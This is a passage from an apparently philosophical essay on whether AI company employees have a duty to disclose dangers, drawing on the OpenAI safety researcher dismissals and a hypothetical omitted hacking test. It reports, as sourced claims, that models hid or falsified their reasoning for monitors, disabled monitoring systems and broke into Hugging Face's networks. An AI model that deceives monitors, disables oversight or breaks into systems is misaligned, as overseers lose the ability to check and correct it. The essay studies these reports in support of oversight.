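4. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account.
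5. Confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation keep employees from warning anyone outside, and ordinary whistleblower laws help little because they focus on illegal conduct.

Therefore the companies should let employees warn others and should not punish them for it.

This conclusion is about what the companies should do. Someone could accept it and still think that an employee who stays silent has done nothing wrong. To show that she has a duty to disclose, one would have to show that disclosure could prevent a particular danger, that the others who know of the danger are unwilling to act, that her losses would be bearable, and that the danger outweighs her promise. The signatories claim none of this about any particular employee, and they did not need to, because they were asking for employees to be free to speak.

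Each requested commitment to protect employees who speak up would take away an excuse for silence. An employee who can report to a regulator anonymously without risking her shares can't easily say that speaking would ruin her. A company that granted every request would therefore leave its staff with a stronger duty to warn than they have now.

The signatories accepted that once employees have an adequate way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, they should use it before going public. Until then, they should remain free to go public. This makes going public a last resort in the sense of the last step an employee takes, but the letter does not require employees to find out whether a colleague is already acting.

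Of the five signatories who still worked at one of the companies, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously, which is some evidence that the fear in premise 5 was real.

### What outsiders already know

Insiders can be the last resort only if they know something other people don't. The insiders who spoke to Mills in November 2026 said that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than those the public can use. They said these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some have reportedly hidden their reasoning, or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, so they could hardly have discovered this themselves.

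These sources are anonymous, and an outsider can't check what they said without knowing which model did what in which test. But many employees own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed, so they have a financial reason to play down the danger, which makes their alarm more credible. The sources also made the general warning public by talking to a reporter, so a colleague who has nothing more specific to add can no longer claim that nobody outside the company knows.

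Outsiders have other sources too. AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report. California now requires developers to report critical incidents to the state. By 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) was asking OpenAI about design changes that might make its Astra model's reasoning harder to follow, and noted that OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra would be less easy to monitor. OpenAI has also disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

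Outside evaluators see only what a company shows them. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in September that the Hugging Face investigation was limited in scope and that OpenAI had not released some logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). METR had left open whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff much the same access as employees. But Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Anthropic excluded some subjects from what its staff should share, including the design of its models, because it said such information was at high risk of leaking. That is a fair reason, but a model's design may also determine whether anyone can monitor it.

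Insiders may also know of a danger much earlier than outsiders. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from House Democrats, who relied on *The New York Times*, about two OpenAI employees who went to executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, the employees warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Only people inside OpenAI could have warned anyone before the break-in.

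People outside AI companies also know that AI is dangerous, but often only insiders know about a particular danger before it hurts someone, or about a test that a company has left out of its system card.

### Secret facts and general opinions

An employee can keep a promise of confidentiality and still say that AI may kill everyone. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces public posts by three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed. Mikita Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development.

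A non-disclosure agreement doesn't cover opinions like these unless they reveal something secret, although a non-disparagement clause might forbid some of them. Someone who holds such an opinion is also unlikely to be the last person able to express it. *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, in The Straits Times, reports the dismissed researchers' claim that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. If one of the 400 had stayed silent, the public would have learned almost exactly as much.

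A regulator who learns a specific fact, such as "The model broke into 30 test networks in May, and the company left this out of its system card," knows what to check and which release to delay. Confidentiality clauses also cover this kind of fact, so the argument about last resorts matters most for employees who know one.

An employee could take a middle course by advising a regulator to ask the company for the results of all its network tests from May, without revealing those results herself. She would still disclose that the tests took place, but much less than if she handed over the logs. This works only if the regulator has the power to demand the results.

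### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over Wang, Korbak and Balesni is partly about the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. Researchers read it to catch models misbehaving. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to do this, and Wang was a co-author. At OpenAI, she was a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

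During the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and wrote a similar proposal with colleagues. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni says he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

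On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique had made Astra more powerful but its thinking less transparent. OpenAI began to investigate the leak and suspected the three researchers of telling an outsider about its model designs. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the firings, on 1 October.

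OpenAI said that day that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Its research leaders added on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond the researchers' own account. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces their statement, in which they also said they generally keep employment matters private. OpenAI has not said what the sensitive information was. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

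The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had done, and each reports hearing a different reason. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Forlini's questions. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denies leaking any in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

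Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked nearly a year earlier. She also says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

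On 8 October the dismissed researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere, and keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR, and wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also reports their claim that they communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. OpenAI answered that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

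Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired the researchers after an investigation into how they had handled information, that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang opened an executive's email. The two sides disagree about whether any secret left the company and why OpenAI fired the researchers.

More information has come out since, but it doesn't answer either question. The details about the phones emerged later in October. OpenAI also announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, so it had not cut off outside evaluators, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Casar asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", though no one has shown that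 they were.

### Why the dismissals don't settle the question

By the researchers' account, they were not whistleblowers in October, because they had done authorised work and raised their concerns with managers and the board. If that is right, they did not have to break a promise of secrecy, and OpenAI either retaliated against them or made a bad mistake. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people. If OpenAI is right, the researchers broke its rules, but "mishandling" could mean anything from careless use of an app to a deliberate leak of its most valuable designs.

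The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose investigators think it 10% likely that an employee is leaking. If 90% of leakers and half of innocent researchers use disappearing messages, finding them should raise that probability only to about 17%. The setting may also have deleted messages that would have cleared the three. An employee who talks to outside evaluators would be wise to get permission in writing and keep the conversation somewhere the company can later check it.

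Even if a leak to The Information were proven, calling it a last-resort disclosure would also require showing that Astra's design was a serious danger and that publicity could reduce it. Balesni says that by August he was discussing his proposal with people at the top of the company, so it is not clear that every less drastic step had failed. A senator asked about the design eight days after the article appeared, which suggests that publicity may have done some good. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called the reporting confused, worried about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If that worry was justified, the article could have spread a dangerous idea.

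Korbak says the dismissals have made his former colleagues afraid to talk to outside organisations. He is not a neutral witness, but some employees have probably become more cautious. An employee who expects to be fired for such a conversation has a better excuse for staying silent under premise 4 of the argument for a duty to disclose. But if her colleagues stop talking to METR, it will learn less, and she is more likely to be the only person who can pass on what she knows.

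### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, about three weeks before the dismissals. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely thought their work might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying he had heard executives and senior researchers express this fear in private. He named none of them in that statement and described no secret design or test result.

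The post had more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have earned any shares. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. So he had no particular wrongdoing to report, although newspapers call him a whistleblower. Premise 5 hardly applied, because he could say what he wanted without breaking a confidence.

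Coxon was not the last person able to say this either. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied, without resigning, that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Coxon may still have achieved a good deal. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development, but the Hugging Face reports had already alarmed many people, so it is hard to tell how much difference he made. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council and called for some kind of slowdown. The council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

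But an agency can't learn from a general warning which model to hold back on Friday. Coxon also gave up his chance of seeing the next alarming test result at Anthropic. That loss may not matter much when an employee has many colleagues who share her opinion. An evaluator who is the only person checking for a certain kind of risk should consider who will check for it if she leaves.

### Builders and bystanders

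Coxon first took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to safety work. He decided against the move because even safety work "felt like being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. If he is right, everyone who works on AI at these companies shares some responsibility for the race.

That seems too strong. A researcher who trains a model helps give it its abilities, including the dangerous ones. An evaluator who discovers those abilities has not made the model more dangerous, and her discovery may lead someone to fix it. But she can still contribute to harm if the company publishes her tests as evidence that the model is safe and leaves out the one that suggests otherwise, because her good work then makes a misleading document more convincing.

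A builder is responsible for his part even if the company could easily find someone else to do his job, just as a getaway driver is responsible for his part in a robbery even if the gang had other drivers to choose from. But being easy to replace is a reason to doubt that resigning will protect anyone. When Coxon resigned, he stopped contributing to future models, but the models he had already helped to train did not become any safer.

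A researcher who trained a dangerous model should accept greater losses than a bystander to prevent the harm. If Ross was right that the duty not to harm is weightier than the duty to help, her promise of confidentiality may not outweigh her duty to stop doing harm, even if the same promise might outweigh a bystander's duty to help.

Like the boiler engineer, an employee who helped build the model must stop adding to the danger even if a colleague has already reported it. But her part in building it doesn't make her evidence any stronger. If she has only a vague fear about the model, she has no more to tell a regulator than a stranger with the same fear.

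### A test result missing from the system card

The engineer at the AI company is testing a model that her company will release in ten days. Without human help, the model breaks into 30 of 100 test networks built to resemble those of hospitals. The published system card describes her other tests but not this one. The head of safety tells her that he removed it because it would worry customers. She complains to the board, which supports him, and nobody else knows the result.

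A government cybersecurity agency could repeat the test, but it has no procedure for such reports and can't promise to keep her name secret. Her contract forbids disclosure. She would probably lose her job and $300,000 in shares she has not yet earned, but she has savings and could find other work.

Premise 1 is that a serious harm is likely. She still estimates a 1% chance of an attack on hospitals that would kill 2,000 patients, or 20 expected deaths. If an impartial expert who saw her logs would accept that estimate as reasonable, the danger is serious enough.

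Premise 2 depends on whether the agency can persuade the company to delay the release and fix the problem. If its staff have a 30% chance of doing so, her report saves six lives on average.

Premise 3 also holds. Everyone else who knows about the danger has decided to do nothing, and outside evaluators and customers are relying on the system card. They may be less likely to look for the danger than if the company had published nothing, because the card gives the impression that someone already has.

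As for premise 4, the van driver below the dam probably had a duty to give up a year's wages to save one angler. The employee can bear her losses at least as easily as the driver could, and six lives are at stake. She is also more than a bystander, because her tests make the card convincing.

Premise 5 is also true. The promise covers the result, and the company and the public both have an interest in keeping the method of attack from criminals. But the company has little claim to her silence about the existence of a test it left out of a document meant to inform people about the model's risks. The agency needs her result and enough detail to repeat the test safely, but not the model's whole design.

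She therefore has a duty to tell the agency early enough for its staff to repeat the test before the release. She should also refuse to work on another misleading system card.

If ten colleagues also know the result, she should ask whether any of them is going to the agency, and when. If one has already given the agency the logs, she can leave the report to him. If all ten are waiting for someone else, premise 3 still holds. Having colleagues who know also makes reporting safer for her, since the company has eleven people to suspect and all eleven could sign the report. But if most of them think a flaw in the test caused the break-ins, she needs to hear why before acting, because their reasons may justify lowering her estimate.

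If instead the agency has an office that takes confidential reports and can order a delay, she has hardly any excuse for silence. With a 70% chance of a delay, her report would save 14 lives on average. Confidentiality would protect her less than most people, because she ran the test and her managers will suspect her first. The office could reduce that risk by demanding the results of every network test from several companies at once. She should not go to a newspaper while the office still has time to act. The signatories of the 2024 letter would presumably agree, since they accepted that employees should use a working channel first.

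The company might publish the card but cancel the release and keep the model for its own researchers. Criminals would then have to steal the model to use it, which makes her hospital scenario less likely. But the model could still do damage by itself. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

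If her estimate falls to 0.1%, the expected number of deaths is two, and a report with a 30% chance of success would save 0.6 lives on average. That may not be enough to require her to break her promise and lose her job. With no release date to meet, she also has more time to press for better security inside the company. If the company then gives the model internet access, she has to raise her estimate again. The harm could begin that day, and no customer will be able to discover it first.

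Her evidence might also be much weaker. Suppose the model got into only one network, once, and somebody may have left the password in the test files by mistake. No impartial expert would accept her 1% estimate on that basis, so premise 1 fails. The company may have had a good reason to leave the result out. She should repeat the test, which might take an afternoon. If her managers forbid it, she can report that they refused to find out whether the model is dangerous, without claiming to know that it is.

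The case is hardest when the employee can only turn to the press. The agency replies that it has no power over unreleased software, and no other authority will take her report. She can tell a journalist that the system card omits a failed security test, without explaining how the model got in. But the journalist can't repeat the test, so he will want documents, and she must make sure they contain nothing an attacker could use.

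Suppose the story has a 40% chance of delaying the release, but adds a 0.1% chance that someone builds a similar tool and kills 2,000 people. On average, it prevents eight deaths and causes two, so it saves six lives, as many as her report to the agency would have saved in the original case. But the burden on her is heavier, because legal protection for disclosure to the press is often weaker or absent, the company may sue, and other AI companies may never hire her. Her promise is also a stronger reason against telling a newspaper than against telling an agency.

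She is permitted to go to the press, because careful disclosure is now the only way to protect the patients. Whether she must go depends on how much worse off she would be. If she would lose only her job and her shares, she still seems required to go, given the six lives at stake. If a lawsuit could take her home, or if dismissal would force her family to leave the country, speaking to the journalist would be good but probably not required, because the danger is only 1%.
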